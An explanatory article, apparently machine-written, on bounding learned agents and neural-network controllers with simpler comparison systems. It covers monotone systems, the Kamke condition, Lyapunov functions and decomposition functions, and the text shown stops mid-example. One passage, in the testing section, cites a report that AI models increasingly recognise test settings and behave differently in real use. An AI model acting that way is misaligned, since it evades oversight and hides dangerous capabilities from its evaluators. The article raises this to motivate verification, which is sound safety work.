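# Bounding a Complex Learned Agent by Simpler Comparison Systems

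## What does it mean to bound an agent by simpler systems?

A comparison system is a simple mathematical system whose path provably stays above or below the path of a more complicated one. The idea comes from differential equations, where mathematicians have long used comparison theorems to estimate solutions they could not write down. Engineers now apply it to agents, which are controllers, robots and other programs that observe a situation and act on it. An agent's inner workings may be too complex to analyse directly. A pair of comparison systems, one above the agent and one below, is called a *bracket*, and the agent's path must stay between them.

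### States, policies and closed loops

The *state* of a system is a list of numbers that, together with the system's future inputs, determines its future behavior. The *dynamics* are the rule for how the state changes. In continuous time, the rule is a differential equation, x' = f(x), where x is the state and x' is its rate of change. In discrete time, it is an update, x⁺ = F(x), which maps the current state to the next one.

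Take a room whose only state is its temperature x, with air at 10 degrees outside. The room loses heat in proportion to the gap, and a heater adds u degrees per hour:

x' = −0.5(x − 10) + u

An agent chooses the action u using its *policy*, a rule that maps states to actions. Once the agent is running, its actions change the temperature, which in turn determines its next actions, forming a *closed loop*. Outside influences that nobody controls, such as a draught or an hour of sun, enter the loop as a *disturbance* w. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) writes this loop as x_{k+1} = f(x_k, π(x_k, η_k), w_k) for planners that use a neural network to propose a robot's path, where π is the policy and η_k stands for the random numbers these planners draw.

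The agent is *learned* if a training procedure, working from data or from trial and error, set its policy, and no programmer wrote the rule out. Most learned agents today are neural networks. A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by constants called weights, adds further constants, and puts the results through a simple bent function, very often the ReLU, max(0, z), which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A complete network for the heated room could be as small as this:

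u = max(0, 17.5 − x) − max(0, 12.5 − x)

It heats at the full 5 degrees per hour when the room is at 12.5 degrees or colder, and its output falls linearly to zero at 17.5 degrees, above which it stays off. At 15 degrees it supplies 2.5 degrees per hour, which exactly replaces the heat the room is losing, so the room stays at that temperature. Anyone can understand this policy by reading it, but nobody can do the same for a network with millions of weights. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, also points out that people train networks for precisely those tasks they cannot define mathematically, such as recognising a cat, so there is no definition against which to prove the network correct. We can still prove narrower properties, such as that a robot never exceeds a certain speed.

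Statements of that kind concern the *reachable set*, which contains every state the closed loop can be in at a given time, over all allowed starting states and disturbances. Maler (2014), in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, specifies disturbances only as a set of possible values, without probabilities, and contrasts reachability with simulation. A simulation follows one starting state and one disturbance to the end, while a reachability computation carries all of them forward together, step by step, and in Maler's words "can sometimes replace an infinite number of simulations".

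### A bracket for a heated room

Unlike single numbers, vectors need a convention for what "above" and "below" mean. The usual one compares them entry by entry, so that a ≤ b when every entry of a is at most the matching entry of b. If each vector lists the temperatures of two adjoining rooms, (18, 20) is below (19, 21), but (18, 20) is neither above nor below (19, 17). Because some pairs can't be ordered, mathematicians call the order *partial*. The vectors between a lower corner a and an upper corner b form a *box*, which is a rectangle in two dimensions. A box in ten dimensions has 1,024 corners, but a and b are enough to describe it completely, using twenty numbers in all. A bracket is in effect a moving box, with the lower comparison system tracing one of these two corners and the upper system tracing the other.

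Suppose the room starts at 15 degrees and an outsider knows nothing about the agent except that the heater delivers between 0 and 5 degrees per hour. The comparison systems are two heaters, one stuck at 0 and the other at 5. With the first in the agent's place, the room cools toward 10 degrees along the curve 10 + 5e^(−t/2) and is at 11.84 after two hours. With the second, it warms toward 20 along 20 − 5e^(−t/2) and is at 18.16 after two hours. Extra heat at any moment never leaves this room cooler later (this needs a proof, though here an easy one). The true temperature after two hours therefore lies between 11.84 and 18.16, whether the agent is a thermostat, a coin-flipper or a network with a billion weights.

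The same argument holds if a draught or sunlight also affects the temperature, though the numbers change. If the disturbance adds or removes up to 1 degree per hour, the lower system has an input of −1 degree per hour and the upper system has an input of 6, so the range after two hours widens to between 10.58 and 19.42 degrees.

Control theorists call a system *monotone* when it behaves like this room. The classical definition covered systems without inputs, and *Monotone Control Systems* extends it to systems with inputs. Under the extended definition, if one run of a system starts at least as high as another and its input is at least as high at every moment, its state stays at least as high. Many systems are not monotone, and for them, two runs at the extreme inputs don't guarantee bounds on the other runs.

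### What testing leaves out

We usually learn how an agent behaves by running it and watching. Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* illustrates the problem with this using a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Each multiplication took only some tens of microseconds, but trying every possible one would have taken more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal a program's bugs but never prove that there are none. He proposed using the mechanism's structure in the argument instead of treating it as a black box. A bracket also uses the mechanism's structure, but it can need very little of it. For the room, it was enough to know that the heater has limits and that heat warms.

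If a behaviour occurs on a fraction ε of test inputs, then ln(1/η)/ε random tests are enough to see it at least once with probability 1 − η, as Srivastava (2026) shows in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. For a behaviour that occurs on one input in 10,000, 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 tests, which is often feasible. The problem is harder when the inputs in use differ from those in testing. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow and whose owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip. Suppose the car might always fail in snow and never otherwise, and snow makes up one test input in 10,000. After 1,600 tests, most likely none of them snowy, a safe car and a dangerous one will usually have identical records. Srivastava's bound then implies that any method of estimating the failure rate in use from those records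 will, in the worst case, be off by more than 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Unlike the snow, an agent may behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it has become more common for general-purpose AI models to distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Bounds that are derived without assumptions about the agent's motives or habits are not affected by this. The heated room stays between its bounds even if the agent behaves well during the inspection and spitefully afterwards. The bounds would fail if a premise about the room were false, for example if the heater could actually deliver 7.

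### Soundness, tightness and tractability

A bracket is *sound* if it includes every behaviour that is possible under the stated assumptions. Albarghouthi insists on soundness because anyone who declares that a property holds must have accounted for every behaviour of the network. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since "between absolute zero and a million degrees" is a sound bracket for the room's temperature. A useful bracket must also be *tight*, with bounds close to what can actually happen, and *tractable*, meaning that a computer can produce it in the time available.

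It is hard for a bound to be sound, tight and quick to compute at once. The exact reachable set would be sound and perfectly tight, but *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) notes that it can be computed only in rare special cases, even for linear systems. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* calls the computation intractable for nonlinear systems under neural-network control. Running a thousand simulations and marking their highest and lowest values would be quick and would fit the data closely, but the resulting bound would not be sound.

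A guarantee must be sound, so methods trade accuracy for efficiency. Coogan, in *Mixed Monotonicity for Reachability and Safety in Dynamical Systems*, describes this trade-off and explains why speed matters. Some controllers solve a new optimisation problem every few milliseconds, with future states among its constraints, and some verification methods require thousands or even millions of separate reachability computations. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, surveyed the methods for neural-network controllers and found that the fast ones gave bounds too loose to verify anything useful, while the tighter ones were too slow to run while the system operates.

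How tight the bracket is also depends on which agents it is meant to cover. The range from 11.84 to 18.16 is as tight as possible for the set of all permitted agents, because that set includes the two stuck heaters, which reach the two ends. But the range is loose for the small network above, which keeps the room at 15 degrees permanently when started there, while the bracket spans more than six degrees.

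Knowing something about the agent can tighten the bounds. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) divides the state space into small cells, works out which actions the network could give somewhere in each cell, and then assumes that it may give any of those actions anywhere in the cell. Between 14 and 16 degrees, the room's network always heats at a rate between 1.5 and 3.5. Two heaters, one stuck at each of those rates, give bounds of 14.21 and 15.79 on the temperature after one hour. These bounds are sound because neither heater's path has left the range from 14 to 16 by then. The bounds for an arbitrary agent after one hour are 13.03 and 16.97, which is two and a half times as wide a range. The tighter bounds require bounding the network's outputs first, which is quick for two ReLUs.

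### Which bound is the worst case?

One of the two systems is the worst case and the other the best only if the quantity of interest always rises or always falls as the state increases. If the room stores medicine that spoils above 19 degrees, the upper system is the worst case. It crosses 19 degrees after about 3.2 hours, so the medicine is safe from any agent until then. The lower system is the worst case if the concern is an elderly tenant catching cold.

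*Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) generalizes the medicine case to *lower-closed* requirements. A requirement is lower-closed if, whenever one course of events satisfies it, every course of events below that one does too. "Stay under 19 degrees" is an example. If the system is monotone, checking the upper comparison system is enough for such a requirement, because everything else the system can do lies below it. "Stay above 12 degrees" is upper-closed, so checking the lower comparison system is enough.

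Many quantities people care about neither increase nor decrease consistently as temperatures rise. If the tenant's discomfort is the distance from 17 degrees, the greatest possible discomfort after two hours is 5.16, at the lower bound, but the least is zero, at 17 degrees, which lies strictly between the two comparison systems' temperatures. The largest temperature difference the bracket allows between two rooms has one room at its upper bound and the other at its lower bound. The rooms may be unable to reach those temperatures together, for instance if they share a heater, so this limit, though valid, may be pessimistic.

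### Outer bounds and inner bounds

A bracket is an *outer* bound. It contains the reachable set, so the system cannot reach any state outside it. An *inner* bound is a set contained in the reachable set, so the system can reach each state in it from some permitted start under some permitted disturbance. "Inner" does not mean "lower", and the lower and upper comparison systems both belong to the outer bound. Wetzlinger and colleagues use outer approximations to prove safety and inner ones to disprove it. A successful test provides the simplest inner bound, a single state that the system has been shown to reach.

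The difference matters most when an outer bound overlaps the forbidden region, because the overlap alone doesn't show whether the agent can enter that region. Suppose the limit is 18 degrees at the two-hour mark and the outer bound reaches 18.16. If the agent may do anything, the violation is real, since leaving the heater on full produces it. Constant settings from 0 to 5 produce every temperature from 11.84 to 18.16, so in this case the inner and outer bounds coincide. If the agent is the small network, it stays within the limit, and a tighter outer bound would show this.

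An engineer facing such an alarm would like both kinds of bound, as close together as possible. For linear systems, Wetzlinger and colleagues developed an algorithm that refines an outer and an inner approximation until the outer one proves the requirement or the inner one refutes it. Nonlinear systems are harder, and for many of them the exact question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it in every case. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) computes an inner bound for systems of ordinary differential equations by taking an outer bound and removing everything that the boundary of the starting set might reach. This is safe because the paths of a well-behaved differential equation never cross, so states that start on the boundary of the set end on the boundary of the reachable set, and everything inside that boundary is reachable.

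## When does one system stay above another for all time?

The bracket for the heated room relied on the claim that extra heat never makes the room cooler later. This follows from the *comparison lemma*, which turns an inequality between two rates of change into an inequality between two paths.

### The comparison lemma in one dimension

Suppose v' ≤ f(v), u' = f(u), and v starts no higher than u. Then v never exceeds u, provided f is *locally Lipschitz*. This means that around every point there is a number L such that |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L|a − b| for all a and b near that point. The smallest such L is the *Lipschitz constant* of f there.

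To prove the lemma, suppose v did get above u. The gap d = v − u started at or below zero, so there was a last moment at which it equalled zero before turning positive. From that moment on,

d' ≤ f(v) − f(u) ≤ L·d

and so d·e^(−Lt) cannot increase. But it was zero at that moment, so it can't have become positive afterwards, and the supposition was wrong.

The Lipschitz condition excludes functions such as f(u) = 2√|u|. For this f, both u = 0 and v = t² solve u′ = f(u) starting from zero, yet v rises above u even though every other condition of the lemma holds.

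Only f has to be Lipschitz, not the agent's policy. Any heater limited to 5 degrees per hour gives x' ≤ −0.5(x − 10) + 5. The right-hand side is a straight line in x, and therefore Lipschitz, so the upper bound on the room's temperature holds however abruptly the agent switches the heat on and off. The lower bound follows the same way with the inequalities reversed.

The Russian mathematician Sergey Chaplygin published a theorem of this kind in 1919 and used it to build a method for solving equations. The method starts from two known curves, one below the unknown solution and one above, and finding this first pair is the hard part. Where f bends upward, a tangent line lies below it and a chord lies above it. Chaplygin replaced f with each line in turn and solved the two resulting linear equations to get a closer pair of curves. Repeating this step narrows the gap very quickly. Max Müller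 in the 1920s and Erich Kamke in 1932 extended the inequality to systems of several equations, where it needs a further condition.

### The Kamke condition

Suppose a fan blows cold air into a room at a constant speed x₂, and x₁ is the room's temperature measured from some reference point:

x₁' = −x₂, x₂' = 0

One run starts at (0, 0) and another at (0, 1). The second starts at least as high in both entries, but it follows (−t, 1) while the first stays at (0, 0), so the second immediately has the lower temperature. This happens even though the equations are smooth. *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (Panja and Platzer, 2026) uses the same right-hand side to show that the Lipschitz condition isn't enough in two dimensions.

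The *Kamke condition* fixes this. It requires f_i(x) ≤ f_i(y) whenever x ≤ y and x_i = y_i, so raising the other variables must never lower the rate of change of variable i. If f has derivatives, we can check the condition using the *Jacobian*, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j measures how strongly variable j affects the rate of change of variable i. On a box of states, the Kamke condition holds exactly when every off-diagonal entry is zero or positive. The fan violates it because it puts a −1 off the diagonal. The diagonal entries are unrestricted, so a room may lose heat faster when it is warmer, and a system with one variable always satisfies the condition.

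Hirsch and Smith (2006), in *Monotone Dynamical Systems*, prove that the condition is both necessary and sufficient for a system to preserve order. Coogan notes that the derivative test has to hold only where the derivatives exist. This matters for ReLU networks because their outputs have kinks.

Bounding an agent requires comparing two different systems, and *Viable Control of an Epidemiological Model* (2015) includes a version of the theorem for that case. Let x' = f(x) be the system of interest and y' = g(y) the comparison system, with f ≤ g everywhere and x starting at or below y. If either f or g satisfies the Kamke condition, x stays at or below y for all time.

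The proof looks at the first moment of contact. Suppose g is the one that satisfies the condition. Lift the upper run slightly, by adding a small ε to every entry of its starting point and of its rate of change, so that the two runs begin strictly apart. If they ever meet, there is a first moment at which some entry i of one touches entry i of the other. The gap in that entry has just shrunk to zero, so y_i cannot be rising faster than x_i at that moment. Yet x ≤ y and x_i = y_i there, which gives

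x_i' = f_i(x) ≤ g_i(x) ≤ g_i(y) < g_i(y) + ε = y_i'

and this says that y_i *is* rising faster. The contradiction shows that the lifted run stays above x for every ε, and letting ε go to zero proves the theorem. The Kamke condition supplies the step from g_i(x) to g_i(y), and nothing in the argument needs f to satisfy it.

A designer can therefore bracket a system that does not preserve order, as long as the comparison system does. For example, two rooms like the one above might exchange 0.3 degrees per hour for every degree of difference between them. Warming either room also warms the other, so both off-diagonal entries are 0.3 and the rooms preserve order. If the small network from the first section heats room 1 based on the temperature in room 2, then between 12.5 and 17.5 degrees, each extra degree in room 2 cuts the heating in room 1 by 1. The corresponding off-diagonal entry drops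 to 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, and the closed loop no longer preserves order. The upper comparison system, with the heater in room 1 stuck at 5, still works because it satisfies the Kamke condition and its rates of change are never below the true ones.

### Inputs and discrete steps

Angeli and Sontag's *Monotone Control Systems* extends the condition to systems with inputs. The derivative of every f_i with respect to every input must be zero or positive, as must the off-diagonal entries. For the single room, the derivative with respect to the input is 1. Two other results in the paper help engineers assemble large systems from parts. A chain of monotone systems, each feeding the next, is itself monotone. And if every constant input leads to a single stable resting state, a higher constant input never leads to a lower resting state. A constant heater setting u brings the room to 10 + 2u degrees. If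 the setting varies between two constants, the room's temperature in the long run lies between the resting temperatures for those two settings.

The condition is stricter for agents that act in discrete steps, as many do. An update x⁺ = F(x) preserves order only if every component of F is nondecreasing in every variable, so the diagonal entries of its Jacobian must be nonnegative as well as the off-diagonal ones. In continuous time, two temperatures must become equal before they can switch order, but a discrete step can skip the point where they are equal.

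The heated room shows this if the network reads the thermometer once an hour and holds its setting until the next reading. A room that starts at 14 degrees gets 3.5 degrees of heating per hour and reaches 15.18 after an hour, while one that starts at 16 gets 1.5 and falls to 14.82. The room that started warmer is now cooler, even though the same policy preserved order when it acted continuously. The two stuck heaters still give sound bounds, because the argument relies only on the next temperature rising with both the present temperature and the heater setting.

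### The signed-loop test

The fan example is easy to fix by measuring the fan's slowness, z = −x₂. Then x₁' = z, the negative entry is gone, and the system preserves the order in which "higher" means a warmer room and a slower fan. Flipping the sign of a variable often makes a system that fails the Kamke condition satisfy it. Smith, in *Systems of ordinary differential equations which generate an order preserving flow*, calls the usual condition restrictive and makes these other orders a main theme.

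Hirsch and Smith give a quick test for whether any set of flips makes a system monotone. They state it for systems in which no off-diagonal entry of the Jacobian changes sign from one state to another and no two variables affect each other in opposite directions. The test uses a graph with a dot for each variable and a line between two dots if either variable affects the other. Each line is marked plus or minus according to the effect. Some set of flips works exactly when every closed loop in the graph has an even number of minus signs. To find the flips, one starts from any dot, leaves its variable unflipped, and follows the lines. Each new variable gets the same status as the last, flipped or unflipped, if the line between them is plus, and the opposite status if it is minus. If a loop has an odd number of minus signs, some variable on it would have to be both flipped and unflipped.

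Two species that compete for food have one negative line between them, and flipping the sign of either species makes that line positive. When three species all compete with one another, the lines form a loop with three minus signs, and no set of flips can make all three lines positive.

For agents, the second requirement is the more serious obstacle. In a controller that holds a robot arm in position, velocity raises position, and the controller lowers the velocity when the position is higher. The two variables therefore affect each other in opposite directions, and changing their signs cannot make the loop monotone. Most regulators use this kind of negative feedback. The single heated room avoids the problem only because its feedback acts on the same variable that it measures, and so appears on the diagonal.

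### What order preservation rules out

A system that preserves order has a limited range of stable behavior. The strongest results are about *strongly monotone* systems. If one run of such a system starts at or above another in every entry and strictly above it in at least one, it is strictly above in every entry at all later times. A system has this property if it satisfies the Kamke condition and every variable influences every other, directly or through intermediaries. Morris Hirsch proved in the 1980s that if all runs of such a system stay bounded, then, under mild conditions, almost every starting state leads to an equilibrium, a state that the system stays in once there.

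Order preservation partly explains why most bounded runs of a strongly monotone system settle. Suppose that after some time T a run is above where it began. Because the system preserves order, the state at 2T is above the state at T, the state at 3T is above the state at 2T, and so on. A bounded sequence that only climbs has to converge. Hirsch and Smith show more generally that in a strongly monotone system, a bounded run that is ever above its own starting point ends at an equilibrium. A bounded run that doesn't settle can therefore never rise above any of its earlier states, and few runs meet that condition. For related reasons, no monotone system has a repeating cycle that attracts nearby runs.

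The exceptions can still be as complicated as anything in mathematics. Smale (1976), in *On the differential equations of species in competition*, showed that the standard equations for competing species are compatible with any dynamical behaviour if there are enough species. In the version that Hirsch and Smith set out, n populations x₁, …, x_n have total S and obey

x_i' = x_i · (1 − S + η·p(S)·g_i(x))

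Here p(S) equals 1 near S = 1 and 0 far from it, η is a small constant, and the functions g_i are chosen so that their contributions to the total cancel. The total therefore follows S' = S(1 − S) and approaches 1. On the surface S = 1, the term 1 − S is zero and the equation becomes x_i' = η·x_i·g_i(x), where the g_i can encode any behaviour in n − 1 dimensions, including chaos. Because of the −S in the equation, growth in any one population lowers the growth rates of all the others. The g_i terms cannot reverse this if η is small enough, so the system is purely competitive.

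Reversing time turns a competitive system into a cooperative one, which satisfies the Kamke condition. It also makes the attracting surface S = 1 repelling. A state on the surface still behaves in a complicated way, but the smallest disturbance off the surface ends this behaviour, because a state slightly below it falls towards zero and a state slightly above it grows without limit.

For agents that act in steps, the conclusion is a little weaker. *Chain Transitive Sets for Smooth Strongly Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2012) builds on a theorem that, under smoothness and compactness assumptions, typical runs of a strongly monotone update approach a cycle that repeats every m steps, with the same m for all typical starting states. Such an agent could settle into a fixed routine, but it would not typically do anything more varied.

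An agent with sustained, varied behaviour is therefore unlikely to form a monotone closed loop. For example, a legged robot whose gait recovers from a small shove has an attracting cycle in its joint angles and velocities, so its closed loop cannot be monotone. However, Hirsch's theorem concerns systems with constant inputs, and a monotone system can still keep varying its behaviour if its inputs change. A monotone cruise control can repeatedly speed up and slow down in response to traffic.

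We can still bracket the robot, since only the comparison systems have to preserve order, but the theorems affect how much we can learn from the bracket. Comparison systems of this kind usually settle, after which the bracket is a fixed box. The two stuck heaters, for example, end at 10 and 20 degrees. An agent that flips coins to set the heater will wander between those temperatures forever, and the bracket, though correct at every moment, contains no information about the pattern of its wandering. Every order-preserving system above the agent may also be far above it. In that case, it is better to split the dynamics into a rising and a falling part with a decomposition function, which the next section explains.

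### Replacing many states by a few numbers

A comparison system can have far fewer variables than the system it bounds, though those so far have had the same number. In the late nineteenth century, Aleksandr Lyapunov studied stability using a single number V(x), now called a *Lyapunov function*. It is zero at the resting state, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every run, much as friction reduces the energy of a swinging pendulum. If V' ≤ −cV for some positive c, the comparison lemma gives V(t) ≤ V(0)·e^(−ct), however the individual state variables behave.

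The same device works when a learned component is unknown apart from a limit on its size. Consider

x' = −3x + g(x), with |g(x)| ≤ |x| + 0.5

where −3x is a known restoring force and g is the output of some network. Let v = |x|. The restoring force shrinks v at rate 3v, and at worst g pushes outward with its full strength, so

v' ≤ −3v + (v + 0.5) = −2v + 0.5

The comparison system u' = −2u + 0.5 has the solution u(t) = 0.25 + (u(0) − 0.25)·e^(−2t). If |x| starts at 2, it is at most 0.49 after one unit of time, at most 0.255 after three, and at most 0.25 in the limit. No smaller limiting bound follows from the same information, because g(x) = |x| + 0.5 is permitted and makes x converge to 0.25.

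The same argument holds when x is a vector of a thousand numbers and |x| is its length. That length grows or shrinks no faster than the worst-case push along the vector, so v satisfies the same inequality, and one equation bounds a thousand-dimensional closed loop.

A bound on the size of g ignores its direction. The network g(x) = −x helps the restoring force pull the state towards zero, but the comparison system counts it as an outward push. This matters more when the limit on g is larger. With |g(x)| ≤ 4|x| + 0.5, the comparison system is u' = u + 0.5, which grows exponentially, even though the permitted network g(x) = −4x would bring x to zero faster than the restoring force could alone. A norm can therefore show that a learned term is too weak to do harm, but not that a strong one is helpful.

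For a system made of several parts, a single number is often too crude, and Richard Bellman and V. M. Matrosov each published a remedy in 1962. A *vector Lyapunov function* assigns one number to each part. Suppose two copies of the loop above disturb each other, each adding a push of at most c times the other's size. Then

v₁' ≤ −2v₁ + c·v₂ + 0.5, v₂' ≤ −2v₂ + c·v₁ + 0.5

The off-diagonal entries are both c, which is never negative because it measures how large an influence can be and ignores its sign. A comparison system built from sizes therefore always satisfies the Kamke condition, even if the parts interact through negative feedback. With c = 0.5, both sizes end at or below 1/3. With c = 2 or more, the bounds grow without limit, so the method no longer shows that the sizes stay bounded.

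*On the Existence of Block-Diagonal Solutions to Lyapunov and H∞ Riccati Inequalities* (2019) carries out this reduction for linear systems with inputs by replacing each block of states and each input with its length. The resulting small system bounds the states and outputs of the large one. The reduction is greater for systems with delays, whose rate of change depends on the recent past. The state of such a system is a stretch of its history, which no finite list of numbers describes. *Vector Lyapunov-Krasovsky functionals, higher derivatives of Lyapunov-Krasovsky functionals and boundedness of solutions* (2026) bounds these systems by a finite set of ordinary differential equations. The right-hand sides of these equations need only be continuous, so there may be several solutions from the same starting point, as there were with 2√|u|, and the highest of them gives the bound.

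Good Lyapunov functions are difficult to find by hand, so Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis*, trained neural networks to find them. They tested this on a network of ten coupled oscillators with two state variables each, to certify a region of starting states from which all ten return to rest. Existing solvers could not handle all twenty variables at once, so the team trained one Lyapunov function per oscillator and checked the oscillators and their couplings piece by piece. This left ten numbers to track, one for each oscillator.

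The couplings considerably shrink the region that can be certified. Liu and colleagues measured the loss by the factor by which they had to multiply the levels certified for isolated oscillators, so 1 would mean no loss. In the more sparsely coupled network, neural Lyapunov functions gave factors between 0.27 and 0.33, compared with 0.15 for polynomial ones from an established method. In the denser network, two of the three neural architectures reached 0.21 and 0.23, compared with 0.09 for the polynomials, and the third, with two layers of 20 neurons, failed to certify any region. Successful verifications took between 5 and 13 hours. The systems had known equations, and only the Lyapunov functions were learned. With a learned agent in the loop, someone must also prove that a limit such as |g(x)| ≤ |x| + 0.5 holds for the agent's own network at every state in the region, not only at the states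 in a test set.

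## How can a system that does not preserve order be bracketed?

The comparison systems of the last section ignore negative feedback. For the two connected rooms, whose network heats room 1 less when room 2 is warmer, the upper system had the heater in room 1 fixed at 5. This bound is sound but looser than necessary, because the real heater runs at full power only when room 2 is cold. A *decomposition function* includes the feedback in the bounds. It works on two copies of the state, so that the lower bound on room 2 can set the upper bound on the heating in room 1.

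To have numbers to compare, suppose room 2 has a heater of its own that supplies a steady 2.5 degrees per hour. While room 2 is between 12.5 and 17.5 degrees, the closed loop is

x₁' = −0.8x₁ − 0.7x₂ + 22.5

x₂' = 0.3x₁ − 0.8x₂ + 7.5

and both rooms rest at 15 degrees. As before, the −0.7 is 0.3 from the wall minus 1 from the heater.

### Two copies of the state

Room 1 warms fastest when room 2 is at its coldest. An upper bound on room 1 should therefore use the lower bound on room 2, and a lower bound on room 1 should use the upper bound on room 2. Write x̂ for a second copy of the state, and substitute it wherever one variable pushes another down:

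d₁(x, x̂) = −0.8x₁ − 0.7x̂₂ + 22.5

d₂(x, x̂) = 0.3x₁ − 0.8x₂ + 7.5

In general, take a system x' = f(x, w) whose disturbance w lies between w_min and w_max. A decomposition function for it is a locally Lipschitz function d(x, w, x̂, ŵ) with these properties:

- When the copies agree, d is the original dynamics: d(x, w, x, w) = f(x, w).
- Raising x_j never lowers d_i, for every j other than i.
- Raising x̂_j never raises d_i, for every j including i.
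- Raising an entry of w never lowers d_i, and raising an entry of ŵ never raises it.

A system that has such a function is *mixed-monotone*. If f satisfies the Kamke condition and never decreases as w increases, then d(x, w, x̂, ŵ) = f(x, w) is such a function, so every monotone system is mixed-monotone.

The second property excludes j = i because, in continuous time, two runs must agree in entry i before they can swap order there. The Kamke condition leaves the diagonal of the Jacobian unconstrained for the same reason. This argument does not apply to x̂_i, which belongs to the opposite corner of the box and can differ between the two runs even when x_i does not.

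The exemption can make the bounds much tighter. *On sufficient conditions for mixed monotonicity* (Yang, Mickelin and Ozay, 2018) uses a definition without it. For x' = −x, that definition rules out d = −x and leads to d = −x̂, so each bound changes at a rate equal to minus the other bound. The gap between the bounds then grows like e^t, even though the gap between any two real runs shrinks like e^(−t). Abate, Dutreix and Coogan (2020) point out in *Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances* that the stricter requirement is unnecessary in continuous time.

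In discrete time, a decomposition function D for an update x⁺ = F(x, w) must be nondecreasing in every entry of x, including x_i, because a single step can carry x_i past a bound without ever equaling it. For the single heated room whose network reads the thermometer once an hour, the update is F(x) = 17.706 − 0.1804x while the temperature is between 12.5 and 17.5. The slope is negative, so x must enter through the second argument, which gives D(x, x̂) = 17.706 − 0.1804x̂. If the room starts between 14 and 16 degrees, its temperature an hour later lies between the exact limits D(14, 16) = 14.82 and D(16, 14) = 15.18.

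### One run that encloses all the others

Let a be the lower corner of a box of states and b the upper corner. The *embedding system* moves both corners at once:

a' = d(a, w_min, b, w_max)

b' = d(b, w_max, a, w_min)

Unlike the two stuck heaters, the lower and upper comparison systems do not run independently, because each corner's equation contains the other corner. They are independent only when d does not depend on its second copy.

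If both rooms start somewhere between 14 and 16 degrees, the embedding system gives a range of 14.18 to 15.82 for room 1 after an hour, and 14.36 to 15.64 for room 2. If the heater in room 1 were instead held at 0 for the lower bound and at 5 for the upper bound, the range for room 1 would be 12.65 to 17.35. The exact range for room 1 is 14.29 to 15.71.

The proof that this works uses the *southeast order* on pairs of states, in which (a, b) is below (p, q) if a ≤ p and q ≤ b. The name comes from systems with one variable. If we plot a horizontally and b vertically, going up in the order means moving right and down. Going up also makes the box smaller, because its lower corner a rises and its upper corner b falls.

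The embedding system preserves the southeast order. Substituting z = −b turns that order into the ordinary one, so it is enough to check the Kamke condition. Raising z lowers b, which by the third property cannot reduce the rate of any a_i. By the second property, raising a_j for j ≠ i cannot reduce that rate either. The rate of z_i is −d_i(b, w_max, a, w_min), and the same two properties show that raising a, or any entry of z other than z_i, cannot reduce it. All off-diagonal effects are therefore zero or positive, as the Kamke condition requires.

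This is the sign-flipping trick from the last section, except that a variable that would have to be both flipped and unflipped now has one flipped copy and one unflipped copy, which removes the trick's main obstacle.

The enclosure follows in a few lines. Take any run x(t) of the original system that starts inside the box, under any permitted disturbance w(t). Feed w(t) to both copies in d and start both copies at x(0). Since the copies agree, they stay equal and both trace x(t). The pair (x(0), x(0)) is above (a(0), b(0)) in the southeast order, because a single point is a smaller box than the one that contains it. The pair of disturbances (w(t), w(t)) is above (w_min, w_max) for the same reason. The order persists, so at every later time

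a(t) ≤ x(t) ≤ b(t)

The argument holds for any starting state and disturbance we could have chosen, so the box from a(t) to b(t) contains the whole reachable set.

The embedding system has twice as many variables as the original, but it is simpler in that it has no disturbance and a single known starting point, so one ordinary simulation is enough. Coogan uses it on a line of three vehicles that adjust their speeds according to the gaps between them. Speeds and gaps affect each other in opposite directions, and flipping the signs of variables would not make the system preserve order. With initial speeds known to within 0.1 and disturbances of up to 0.1, one run of the embedding system rules out a collision for the first 2.25 units of time.

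The same run also works for agents that act in steps on a continuously changing world. Yang and colleagues prove that the embedding system's state after a fixed time, as a function of its starting pair, is a decomposition function for the map from the original system's starting state to its state after that time. Someone who has a continuous-time decomposition function therefore doesn't need to look for a separate discrete-time one.

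### Finding a decomposition function

For a linear system x' = Ax + Bw, the construction used for the two rooms always works. Let A₁ contain the diagonal of A and its positive off-diagonal entries, and let A₂ contain the sizes of the negative off-diagonal ones, so that A = A₁ − A₂. Split B in the same way into B₁ − B₂, with no exception for the diagonal. Then

d(x, w, x̂, ŵ) = A₁x − A₂x̂ + B₁w − B₂ŵ

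In discrete time, the negative diagonal entries of A also move to A₂.

A system usually has many decomposition functions, and they give different boxes. Someone modelling the two rooms might treat the wall and the heater as separate effects and write the influence of room 2 on room 1 as 0.3x₂ − x̂₂ instead of −0.7x̂₂. This meets every condition, but it lets room 2 be warm at the wall and cold at the thermometer at the same time. The range for room 1 after an hour becomes 13.84 to 16.16, which is wider than the range it started from.

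Nonlinear systems have a recipe too, provided that the off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian, and the derivatives with respect to the disturbance, have known limits. Suppose the effect of x_j on f_i always lies between l and u, where l ≤ 0 ≤ u. There are two options:

- Leave x_j in f_i and add −l·(x_j − x̂_j).
- Replace x_j by x̂_j in f_i and add u·(x_j − x̂_j).

Under the first option, the derivative with respect to x_j is the true derivative minus l, which cannot be negative, and the derivative with respect to x̂_j is l, which cannot be positive. The second option works the same way. The term that each option adds is zero when the copies agree. Each option uses only one of the two limits, so the other may be infinite, and Coogan recommends the option whose limit is smaller in absolute value. The same method applies to disturbances. In continuous time, it needs no limit on the diagonal entries.

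The added terms are what make this recipe loose. Coogan's example is

x₁' = x₂² + 2, x₂' = x₁

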